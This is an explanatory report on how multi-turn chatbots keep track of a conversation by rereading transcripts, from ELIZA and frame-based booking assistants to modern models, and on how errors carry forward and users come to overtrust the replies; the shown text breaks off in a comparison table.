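# Context retention in multi-turn generative AI systems and the errors and overtrust it can produce

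## What a multi-turn system is and what counts as overtrust

A multi-turn generative AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that holds a conversation and uses the earlier messages to write each new reply. This lets a user write "make it cheaper" without explaining what "it" is, and correct or extend an answer instead of starting again. But a mistake in the second reply is also still there when the system writes the tenth, as is anything false that the user wrote along the way. Computer scientists study how this earlier text changes the accuracy of later replies, while psychologists and specialists in human–computer interaction study how much users believe those replies and act on them.

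### Tokens, turns and the context window

Such a system is built on a language model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a computational system that can predict the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after the text "So long and thanks for". To produce writing, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" has been added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Each token the model produces therefore changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, both within a sentence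 and across a long conversation.

A turn is one user message and the system's reply, and the transcript is the full record of turns in order. *Context windows*, a technical documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides each turn into an input phase and an output phase. The input contains the whole earlier conversation plus the new message, and the output becomes part of later inputs.

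The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one request, including its own reply. Anthropic compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model learned from. According to Jurafsky and Martin, models can now work from hundreds of thousands of words or more. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or shorten some of it. Even a sentence well inside the window can have no effect on the reply.

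*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reserves the term "multi-turn" for exchanges in which the model's behaviour at one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones. Asking for a travel budget and then asking the model to trim it is a multi-turn task. The definition excludes independent questions in the same chat, even if they share a topic. For example, if someone asks for the capital of Portugal and then for the population of Porto, the second answer would be the same without the first question.

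The third reply in a multi-turn task depends on the user's three messages and the model's own first two replies, whereas the reply to a standalone question depends only on that question. The model's replies also influence the user, since the second reply helps determine what the user asks next. For this reason, Li and colleagues separate tests that replay a fixed transcript from tests in which the next message depends on the model's reply. Replaying a fixed transcript is enough to measure how a model handles a given history, but not to show what history the model would have produced in a conversation of its own.

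### Four ways a conversation can go wrong

An invented conversation helps to distinguish four failures that are easy to confuse. A woman asks a chatbot to plan four nights in Lisbon for herself and a friend. She has €1,200 for the whole trip and mentions that her friend cannot manage stairs. The chatbot budgets €360 for flights, €440 for a hotel at €110 a night, and €300 for food and local transport. It gives the total as €1,000, but the three items add up to €1,100.

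Her second message asks how to spend the €200 left over. The reply proposes a day trip for €180, which brings the stated total to €1,180. The new addition is correct (1,000 plus 180), but it carries forward an old error in the €1,000 figure, so the plan is €80 over budget while appearing to be €20 under it.

Next she pastes in a list of hotel prices for her dates, most of them close to €160 a night, and asks for a new estimate. The chatbot puts the cost at €120. It reconsidered the old price, as she had asked, but gave it too much weight, so the new figure stayed close to the first guess. With the day trip, by contrast, the chatbot took the old total as given and built on it.

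Worried about the cost, she asks for somewhere cheaper, and the chatbot recommends a guesthouse on the fourth floor of a building without a lift. Her remark about stairs is still in the transcript, in her first message, but it has had no effect on the recommendation. In a much longer conversation, the remark might be literally lost, because the software had already cut that message to make room.

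By now she has received four prompt, tidy, itemised replies. She pays for the guesthouse and the day trip, both non-refundable, without adding up the figures or opening the guesthouse's own page. She trusts the chatbot more than its work warrants. The failure is hers, though the style of the replies may have encouraged it, and it would have been a failure even if the total had been correct.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If she repeated her first message, the model would probably account for the stairs again. If she also pasted in the first reply, she would put the wrong total of €110 back in front of the model. Other things being equal, a system that keeps more of a conversation is less likely to lose a condition but more likely to preserve a mistake. A bad answer alone also makes it hard to tell which failure produced it. The model might have answered €120 because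 it gave too much weight to the first guess, but it might equally have overlooked most of the price list.

### Anchoring in human judgement

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described a version of this last problem, which they called anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. People typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different estimates, each biased towards its starting value.

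In their best-known demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people whose number was 10 and 45 per cent among those whose number was 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

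The anchor can also be a person's own unfinished work, which is closer to the case of the chatbot's hotel estimate. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little from the result.

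Both experiments compare two groups that answer the same question from different starting points, and the gap between their answers measures the anchoring. The same test applies to a model. To call the €120 anchored, one would have to know what the model estimates from the same price list when the €110 is absent from the transcript. If the answer is still €120, the error has another cause. Applied to a model, "anchoring" describes a pattern in its answers and does not imply that the process behind them resembles human thought. Staying near an earlier answer is not always a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman considered such shortcuts economical and usually effective, and a first estimate based on good information deserves some weight in the second.

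### Trust and reliance

The terms for the user's side of the conversation come largely from research on autopilots and industrial control. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces, as the woman does when she pays for the guesthouse.

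Trust influences how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. Someone short of time may follow a plan they half doubt, and someone who trusts a system completely may not use it because switching it on is too much trouble. What people report about their trust can therefore differ from what their behavior suggests. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people relied on a system when they should have.

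Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. By this definition, if a chatbot's accuracy fell as a conversation lengthened, a user who judged it correctly at the first message and kept the same opinion would be overtrusting it by the thirtieth.

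Overreliance is the corresponding error in behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define it as accepting a language model's incorrect output or handing the model decisions it should not make. They describe it as typically unintentional. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. Underreliance is the opposite error of rejecting correct output, which may happen because an earlier mistake has put the user off.

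Which case applies depends on whether the advice was right and whether the user took it. Liao's *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* arranges the four combinations in a grid much like the one below. The names in brackets are the ones *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses for the same outcomes.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
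| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Underreliance (detrimental overriding) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate rejection (corrective overriding) |

Heavy reliance is an error only in the bottom row. Suppose two travellers each receive ten recommendations, nine good and one bad. The first accepts only the nine good ones. The second accepts the bad one and eight of the good ones. Both have accepted nine recommendations, but the first has made no mistakes and the second has made two, overreliance in accepting the bad recommendation and underreliance in rejecting a good one. A third traveller who accepts all ten relies on the system more than either of them and makes one mistake. This is why Raees and Papangelis object to measures that count only how often people agree with a system or switch to its answer.

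The grid leaves out what the user believed beforehand. If someone already held a false belief and then read it in a chatbot's answer, the grid counts this as overreliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. Ten of the papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis deal with this by looking only at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. They can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. The problem is harder to solve in conversations, because the user may have typed the false belief into an earlier message and the chatbot's advice may partly repeat it.

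Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reject judging reliance by how the advice turned out. They imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. When the person is unsure, it is sensible to follow the system, but if the system is wrong in that case, that choice still counts as an error on the grid. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the system could be expected to do better than the person, whatever the result.

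Their standard seems fairer for judging a single decision, and it is close to the idea of overtrust, which compares a person's attitude with what the system can generally do. It is harder to apply because it requires an estimate of how accurate the system is on this kind of question at this point in the conversation, which users seldom have. Experimenters know which answers are right, so most of them count outcomes, and over many decisions a high rate of accepted errors is informative even if no single error is. The grid also fits language models imperfectly because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. The first Lisbon plan, for example, contained three usable estimates and one wrong sum, and a careful reader would have kept the estimates and redone the sum.

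This report first covers the history of how multi-turn systems keep track of a conversation, from the scripted assistants of the 1960s to models that reread transcripts and then to summaries and stored memories. It then covers the failures, starting with those in the model's answers and ending with users' beliefs and trust.

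## Scripted assistants from 1966 to the late 2010s

Before generative models, designers of conversational assistants wrote the replies in advance or wrote rules for assembling them. These programs did not reread the conversation. ELIZA, the first famous one, discarded almost everything the user typed, and later booking systems kept a short list of values, such as a city and a date.

### ELIZA's keyword rules

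In *ELIZA* (1966), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a program of the same name that ran on a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People typed to it on a typewriter, and it took its rules from a separate file called the script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made it respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly rephrases the patient's statements as questions.

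ELIZA scanned each message for keywords, which the script ranked by importance. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two, "I" and "everybody". A rule for "I" would have produced a dull restatement of the sentence. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. The program could therefore reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

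Other replies reused the user's words. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program looked for "you" followed later by "me" and split the sentence into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It then discarded the first part, swapped the pronouns and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb the same way, because the rule did not depend on the verb's meaning. Each pattern had several possible replies, and ELIZA worked through them to avoid repeating itself. When a message contained no keyword, it usually printed a filler such as "Please go on".

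ELIZA also had a small memory. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a message, the program used that message to make an extra reply, which it added to a queue. If a later message had no keyword and an internal counter was in the right state, ELIZA printed the oldest reply in the queue and deleted it. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. Twelve messages later she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". ELIZA produced this seemingly perceptive question because "Bullies" matched none of its keywords.

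Weizenbaum wrote that, apart from this queue, "ELIZA throws away each of its inputs". A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that any continuity readers had noticed in the sample conversation before its last line was "entirely illusionary". Each earlier reply responded only to the message just before it.

The sample is an edited record. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares it with hand-edited printouts in the MIT archives. In a printout from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Lane, Hay and colleagues describe restoring the program from a printout of the original code found in 2021. It held complete conversations again in December 2024. The printout lacks some features described in 1966, including the list of lower-ranked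 keywords to fall back on, so it is probably a different version from the one described.

### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can plausibly act ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise read knowledge and purpose into replies that had neither. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He saw a danger in this because people were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output.

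Weizenbaum's most famous evidence is an anecdote about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted by the Eliza Archaeology project). Later writers named this tendency the ELIZA effect. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together.

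The anecdote is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Someone about to type something private might well ask her employer to leave, whatever she thought of the machine. Weizenbaum also told first-time users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and stay in the role. When they didn't, the replies quickly got worse. Users who followed these instructions would act as if the program understood them, so their behaviour alone is weak evidence of what they believed.

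Weizenbaum planned experiments that could have distinguished belief from pretence. According to Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he built ELIZA mainly to study how people interpret a machine's words, and he left a detailed outline of experiments on understanding and misunderstanding that he never carried out. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study two-person communication, but they were interested in conversation generally. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel came closer to Weizenbaum's question by studying how people make sense of a chatbot's replies, but he never published the results. Shrager also doubts that "delusion" is the right word, because people constantly fill in what others leave unsaid and can usually correct themselves when they guess wrong.

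More recent writers have mostly applied the idea to new systems without testing it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues from an example that the plain meaning of ChatGPT's replies encourages users to misunderstand how it works and what it can do. The claim is plausible, but one example cannot show how common the misunderstanding is. Direct measurements of trust come from later experiments on other systems.

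### Frames, slots and probabilities

A program that books flights has to keep the details a user gives it. GUS, which Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center described in 1977, helped people plan air travel and kept their requirements in a frame, a kind of form with a slot for each thing the program needs to know. Each slot accepts one type of value. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, an appendix to their textbook, with slots for the departure and destination cities and for the dates and times of travel. The destination slot accepts only a city and comes with the question "Where are you going?" The simplest frame-based systems ask such questions until every slot is full, then look up the answer in a database and report it in a ready-made sentence.

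The dialogue state is the frame's contents at a given moment, usually with a label for what the user has just done, such as giving information or asking for it. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a user asks for a cheaper restaurant, and the state is price = cheap. The user then asks for Thai food "somewhere downtown", and the state becomes price = cheap, food = Thai, area = centre. The frame still holds the price condition, so the program does not need the sentence it came from. The program has also replaced "downtown" with "centre", the term its database uses.

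Telephone menus were more rigid than frames. A menu mainly tracked the caller's position in it, so a caller who gave both cities at the first question would have to repeat the second one later. A frame could accept both at once, in either order. Spoken systems could also mishear the caller. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common remedy, in which the recogniser estimates its confidence in its transcription and the system responds accordingly. The system rejects the input if confidence is low, asks "Is that correct?" if it is somewhat higher, repeats the value in passing if it is higher still, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?", and carries on without checking if it is highest.

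Around 2000, researchers began to design systems that kept several possible values for a slot, each with a probability. They treated the user's goal as hidden, so the system had to infer it from unreliable evidence. Suppose a caller says "Austin", the system asks again, and the caller repeats it. The invented figures below show how well each city's name matches the sound.

| City | First hearing | Second hearing | Combined probability |
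|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Austin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| Houston | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

To combine the hearings, the tracker multiplies the two figures for each city and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Austin's product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the three products total 0.26, so its probability is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62. Austin is now much more likely than the other two cities, although it was not the best match either time. A system that kept only its best guess would have stored Boston and then Houston. The calculation assumes that the three cities were equally likely at the start, that the two mishearings were independent, and that the caller did not change their mind between them. A fuller tracker also allows some probability that the goal has changed, since otherwise old evidence would count too heavily against a new request.

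Frames reached a mass market around 2010 with Apple's Siri and other assistants on phones. Amazon's Alexa later used roughly the same design. For each command, such an assistant has to identify a domain, an intent and the values of the slots. In "Wake me tomorrow at 6", the domain is the alarm clock, the intent is to set an alarm and the value of the time slot is 6 o'clock the next day. A designer could write a rule that looked for phrases such as "wake me" or "set an alarm", but most systems relied largely on machine learning, trained on sentences that people had labelled by hand. The replies often still came from templates.

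### A booking in which the user changes the city

Suppose a user types "I need a table for four in Leeds on Friday" to a restaurant-booking assistant. The assistant recognises the intent, chooses the booking frame and fills three of its four slots. The time slot is still empty, so it prints the question attached to that slot, "What time would you like to eat?" The user types "half past seven".

All four slots are now full, so the assistant copies their values into its confirmation template, "A table for [party size] in [city] on [date] at [time]. Is that right?" It prints "A table for 4 in Leeds on Friday at 7.30 pm. Is that right?"

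The user replies "No, make it York". The assistant recognises the message as a correction and York as a city, so it writes York into the city slot.

| Slot | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| City | Leeds | York |
| Date | Friday | Friday |
| Time | 7.30 pm | 7.30 pm |
| Party size | 4 | 4 |

A slot holds one value, so York replaces Leeds. The assistant fills in the same template again and prints "A table for 4 in York on Friday at 7.30 pm. Is that right?" When the user agrees, it searches for a free table using the four values in the right-hand column. Leeds cannot affect the search or any later reply because the state no longer contains it. A generative system handling the same booking would still have both city names in its transcript.

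If the user now types "no, go back to the first city", this assistant cannot recover that city, because the new value has overwritten it, unless the designers also saved earlier values. Overwriting one slot also leaves the others unchanged. If the user had already picked a restaurant in Leeds, the designers would have needed a separate rule to clear the restaurant slot when the city changed. Without that rule, the assistant could end up with York as the city and a Leeds restaurant as the venue.

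### Why users could usually see the failures

Mishearing was a constant problem, but a confirmation question repeated the misheard value to the user, who could reject it with a "no". Correcting it could still be hard. Jurafsky and Martin note that speech recognisers handled corrections worse than ordinary sentences, because frustrated people spoke more loudly or drew out their words, as in "I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston".

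Requests outside the script usually produced an apology, such as "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that". Context also disappeared between commands, since an assistant might close one frame when it finished a task and open an empty one for the next. A user who asked about the weather in York and then said "book a table there" might be asked which city they meant. The question was annoying, but it made it obvious that the assistant had lost the city.

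These failures were visible partly because designers had chosen to show them. DOCTOR hid its failures to understand by responding with vague questions that kept the conversation going. Weizenbaum came to think that such programs should reveal their misunderstandings, and in 1967 he described a new version of ELIZA that could store facts and calculate. In one exchange, a user typed that a ball had a radius of 10 and asked for its area. The program had no definition of a ball, so it stated the assumption that a ball is a circle and asked whether to continue. The user typed "no". The program then proposed a sphere, the user agreed, and it gave the surface area as about 1,257. If it had used its first assumption without stating it, it would have answered about 314, and the number alone would not have shown that this was the area of a circle.

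Frame-based assistants could also fail silently. A system that skipped confirmation when its confidence was high would store a high-confidence mishearing without checking it with the user. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a user asks for an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104, and the system records the right person and room but the wrong time, 11:30. If the system neither confirmed the time nor displayed the entry, the user might not notice the error until after missing the meeting.

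## How generative systems retain a conversation by rereading it

A generative chatbot's software keeps a transcript of the conversation instead of filling in a frame. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole transcript, and the model writes its reply as a continuation of that text. Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot worked this way in 2020, though they could take in only a short stretch of recent conversation. ChatGPT brought the design to a mass audience in November 2022.

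Chatbots still retain a conversation by rereading it. OpenAI's current guide for developers describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", meaning that the model keeps no record of the previous request. Anthropic says that the model behind its programming assistant, Claude Code, also remembers nothing between requests, so with every new message the program resends its instructions, the background information about the project and all the earlier messages.

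### From labelled messages to one sequence

The software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The user role marks what the person typed, and the assistant role marks the model's replies. A system message, usually at the start, holds the developer's instructions, such as "help only with restaurant bookings", and the user normally doesn't see it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives the example of a knock-knock joke, where the request contains "knock knock" from the user, "Who's there?" from the assistant and "Orange" from the user. "Orange" would make little sense alone, but the model can continue the joke because the request includes the two earlier messages.

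Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not its developers trained it to chat. The model cannot take a list of messages as input, so a chat template turns the list into one sequence by adding special tokens that show where each message starts or ends and whose it is. Developers train a model first on a huge body of text and then on conversations marked up in this way, so that it learns what kind of text follows each marker.

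The markers differ even between chat models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts one marker before each user message and another after it, while Zephyr-7B's template starts every message with a marker naming its role. According to Hugging Face, a model given the wrong markers performs drastically worse.

Many templates end with the marker that opens an assistant message. Without it, the model might continue the user's message instead of answering. For example, after "Can I ask a question?", it could write the user's question. With the marker, the most likely continuation is a reply, and the model keeps generating text until it produces a token that marks the end of the message.

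OpenAI (2025) published the exact text that its downloadable gpt-oss models receive in a two-turn conversation. The first request contains the user message "What is 2 + 2?" followed by the opening of an assistant message. The model writes a short working note and then the answer, "2 + 2 = 4." For the second turn, the software removes the note, keeps the question and answer, and adds the new message "What about 9 / 2?" with another assistant opening. The model then reads all of this from the start.

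AI companies handle these working notes, which a model writes in its reasoning mode, in different ways. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recommends dropping them once the model has given its final answer, but keeping them while the model is still using a tool such as a weather service. On some newer models, OpenAI lets developers feed the reasoning from earlier turns back in. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 describe Claude Fable 5.2 as keeping even the reasoning of other Claude models when a conversation moves to it. The text a model rereads can therefore include much that never appeared on the user's screen.

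Roles also affect which instruction the model follows when two conflict. The gpt-oss models rank system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, the assistant's own earlier text, and tool output. If the developer's message forbids bookings after 9 pm, the model should refuse a user who asks for 10 pm. The model learned this ranking in training and has a strong tendency to follow it, but no separate program enforces it. The ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts between statements from the same person, as when a user first asks for Leeds and later for York.

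A role label does not prove who wrote a message. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so the model continues a conversation containing replies it never produced. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model.) Researchers use this ability to study models. They can put a wrong answer into an earlier assistant message in one copy of a conversation and the right answer in another, then compare what the model writes next.

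### The probability of a reply

The whole arrangement fits in one line. Let s be the system prompt, meaning the developer's instructions, u₁ the user's first message, a₁ the first reply, and so on. The reply at turn t is a draw from

P(reply | s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The bar means "given", so this is the probability of each possible reply given everything to the right of the bar. Because the model writes token by token, the probability of a full reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

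The earlier conversation can influence the reply only through the text the model is given. If two people have exactly the same transcript, the model assigns the same probabilities to possible next replies, although the replies it samples may differ. If the software removes a message, that message can no longer affect new replies directly, but it may still influence them through replies the model wrote while the message was in the transcript.

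The replies a₁, a₂ and so on are also on the same side of the bar as the user's messages. In the Lisbon conversation, the second reply was therefore conditioned on the false total of €1,000 from the first reply as well as the true budget of €1,200. A model can learn in training to check earlier figures, and many now often do, but the formula does not separate verified statements from unverified ones. It also does not guarantee that every condition, such as the remark about stairs, affects the reply.

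### What stays the same during a chat

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training. The weights do not change during a chat, so P in the formula is the same function at turn 20 as at turn 1, and only its input has grown.

A chatbot can use a user's correction for the rest of a conversation because the correction is in the transcript. The user may conclude that the chatbot has learned something, but the old mistake can come back in a new chat unless the software has saved the correction as a memory. A company may later train a new model on conversations, but that is a separate process that produces new weights. OpenAI states that it does not train on data sent through its API without the customer's explicit consent.

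Users and even developers can also mistake the key-value cache for memory. As a model processes each token, it calculates intermediate numbers, called keys and values, that let it refer back to that token later. Most of the transcript stays the same from one turn to the next, so the software saves these numbers and reuses them in the next request instead of recalculating them. According to OpenAI, its cache stores these numbers and not the tokens themselves.

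The saved numbers, called a cache, add no knowledge, because anyone with the same model and the same text could calculate them again. *Prefix caching*, documentation from the German language model provider T-Systems, explains that the cache depends only on the tokens so far, so it is valid for any request that begins with exactly those tokens. A model using the cache should give the same probabilities, apart from rounding, as one that recalculates everything. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a minimum cache lifetime of five minutes by default, or an hour at a higher price. When the cache expires, the next reply is slower and costs more, but nothing in the conversation is lost as long as the software still has the transcript.

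The numbers for each token depend on every token before it, so a change near the start of a conversation makes all the later numbers unusable. OpenAI therefore advises developers to add new messages at the end and leave earlier turns unchanged. Removing an old mistake takes more computation than writing a correction after it. For example, changing "Leeds" to "York" in the first message of a long conversation would force the system to process everything after that word again, while adding "make it York" at the end takes only a few new tokens.

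### Conversation identifiers

Developers no longer have to send the transcript themselves. With OpenAI's API, they can send the new message with an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI's server retrieves the rest of the conversation. Google's Interactions API works similarly for its Gemini models. Anthropic introduced its own version, message threads, as a test feature on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's server stores the conversation in a thread that expires five minutes after its last request.

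The model still rereads the old messages, but the server now finds and supplies them, so to a programmer it can look as though the model remembers. OpenAI's billing reflects this rereading. At every turn it charges for all the earlier input tokens in the chain, even though the developer sent only the last message. Google promotes its identifiers partly as a way to save money, but the saving comes from better use of the cache.

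In Google's version, the identifier brings back the earlier inputs and outputs, but not the system instruction or the list of tools, which the developer has to send again with each request. If a restaurant's developer sends the instruction "never book more than eight people" with the first request but forgets it in the second, the model will still have every word the customer typed, but it will no longer have the limit.

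### The cost of rereading

If each user message is 50 tokens long and each reply is 450, each finished turn adds 500 tokens to the conversation. At turn t the model receives the t − 1 finished turns plus the new message, so its input, excluding the system prompt, is 500(t − 1) + 50 tokens. At turn 20 that is 9,550 tokens. The inputs of all n turns add up to 500 × n(n − 1)/2 + 50n tokens, which is 96,000 for 20 turns.

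| Turn | Input at this turn (tokens) | Total input so far (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 2,050 | 5,250 |
| 10 | 4,550 | 23,000 |
| 20 | 9,550 | 96,000 |
| 40 | 19,550 | 392,000 |

The input at each turn grows linearly, but the running total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so the model processes about four times as much input in a conversation twice as long. Over 20 turns, the user types 1,000 tokens and the model writes 9,000, so the total of 96,000 input tokens consists almost entirely of repeats.

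The input at turn 20 contains 1,000 tokens from the user and 8,550 from the model's 19 earlier replies, so about 90 per cent of it is the model's own writing. Experiments can test whether the model needs all of those replies to answer well.

Rereading costs little for one person but a lot for a company with millions of users. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so 96,000 tokens would cost about 38 cents without a cache. Caching lowers the bill considerably. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal rate to save a stretch of text for 30 minutes and a tenth of the normal rate to reuse it. The text must be at least 1,024 tokens long.

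The first two turns of the example are too short to save. From the third turn on, the system saves each new stretch once and reuses everything before it. Of the 96,000 tokens, 600 are charged at the normal rate, 9,550 at the higher rate and 85,850 at the lower one. At these rates, the total is equivalent to about 21,100 ordinary tokens, or 22 per cent of the uncached price, assuming the user never pauses long enough to lose the saved numbers. Even with the discount, the input keeps growing towards the context window's limit.

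### What revising an answer means

When a user asks a chatbot to revise its answer, the model usually generates a new reply with the old one as part of its input. Suppose the woman planning her Lisbon trip asks for a new version of the first plan with the hotel at €160 a night. The correct version has €360 for flights, €640 for the hotel and €300 for food and transport, a total of €1,300. The figures for flights and for food and transport stay the same only if the model copies them correctly, one token at a time. It usually will, but it might change something she wanted to keep. The earlier reply is not edited, so the transcript then contains both plans.

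If the plan is in a separate document, the model can instead make a targeted edit through a tool, an ordinary program that runs when the model writes a request in a fixed format. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss gives the example of a weather service. The model writes the tool's name and the details the tool needs, such as the city, then produces a special token that signals the software to stop generating and run the tool. The software adds the result to the transcript as a new message, and the model continues from there. An editing tool can work the same way, with the model supplying the passage to replace and the new text.

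An edit protects the rest of the document because the program changes only the passage the model specified. But it can also leave related passages out of date. If the model replaces "hotel €440" with "hotel €640" and does nothing else, the plan still gives the total as €1,000. A full rewrite lets the model correct the total too, but it may also introduce errors in the other figures.

Neither method removes the old text from the conversation. Anthropic notes that when a programmer changes a file that Claude has already read, the copy in the conversation stays the same. Claude Code can add a notice that the file has changed, but the old contents remain earlier in the conversation, and the model has to infer from the notice that they are out of date.

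To remove old text, the user has to return to an earlier point in the conversation. Claude Code has a rewind command that cuts the conversation off at an earlier turn, and many chatbots let users edit an earlier message and continue from there. This is a good way to get an independent second answer. If the woman rewound to just before the first plan, she would get a new estimate made without the €110 hotel price in the conversation. It is a poor way to improve the first answer, because the model would no longer have that draft and she would lose everything useful from the turns she dropped.

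Software can also rewrite the history without involving the user, though some newer models limit this. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program alters an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. The error prevents that reasoning from being placed after a conversation different from the one the model had read.

### The restaurant booking again

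If the user makes the same booking on a generative system instead of the scripted assistant, the user's messages are the same, but the model itself writes the question about the time and the sentence that repeats the details. The user again replies "No, make it York".

At this point the scripted assistant had only York in its state, whereas the generative system has the whole exchange. "Leeds" appears twice, in the user's first message and in the model's confirmation, and "York" appears once, at the end. Neither mention of Leeds is marked as out of date, so the model must infer from "No, make it" that York replaces Leeds and that the day, the time and the number of people stay the same.

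A current model will nearly always get this right, since its training text is full of people correcting themselves. It then writes a request to the booking tool with the city as York, the date as Friday, the time as 7.30 pm and the party size as 4. The request looks much like the scripted assistant's filled frame, but the model has just worked out these four values from the conversation, and unless the software saves them, it will work them out again the next time it needs them.

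Suppose, using invented figures, that when the model writes the city it gives "York" a probability of 0.99 and "Leeds" 0.01. If the software draws according to these probabilities, about one booking in a hundred will be for the wrong city. The developer could prevent these errors by having the software always choose the most likely token, but in a conversation confusing enough to make "Leeds" more likely, that setting would produce Leeds every time.

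The booking program may not detect the error. Anthropic's structured outputs feature forces a reply into a set format and can restrict a value to a fixed list. It would stop the model from leaving out the date or naming a city where the restaurant has no branch. But Leeds and York are both on the list, so a request for either would pass.

Rereading also has advantages. If the user types "no, go back to the first city", the model can find Leeds in the transcript, whereas the simple scripted assistant had overwritten it. If the user adds that one guest uses a wheelchair, the model can take this into account even though no designer made a slot for it. And if the user had already chosen a restaurant in Leeds, the model could infer, without a special rule, that the move to York makes that choice useless.

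Developers can combine the two designs. The model interprets the user's sentences, ordinary software stores the resulting values in slots, and a fixed template shows them to the user before payment. The user can then catch a wrong city, as in the older systems. For a booking, this seems clearly better than relying on the transcript alone. This approach is harder for an essay or a conversation about someone's health, where no one can list in advance which values will matter.

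### Scripted and generative systems compared

The table below compares the simplest form of each design. The generative system's main advantage is its wider range, and its main drawback is that its failures are harder for users to notice. It can reply fluently to almost anything, including a request it has misinterpreted, so users have to look for mistakes in the content of the reply.

| | Scripted assistant | Generative system |
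|---|---|---|
| **State** | Named slots with the current values | The transcript, with old and new statements side by side |
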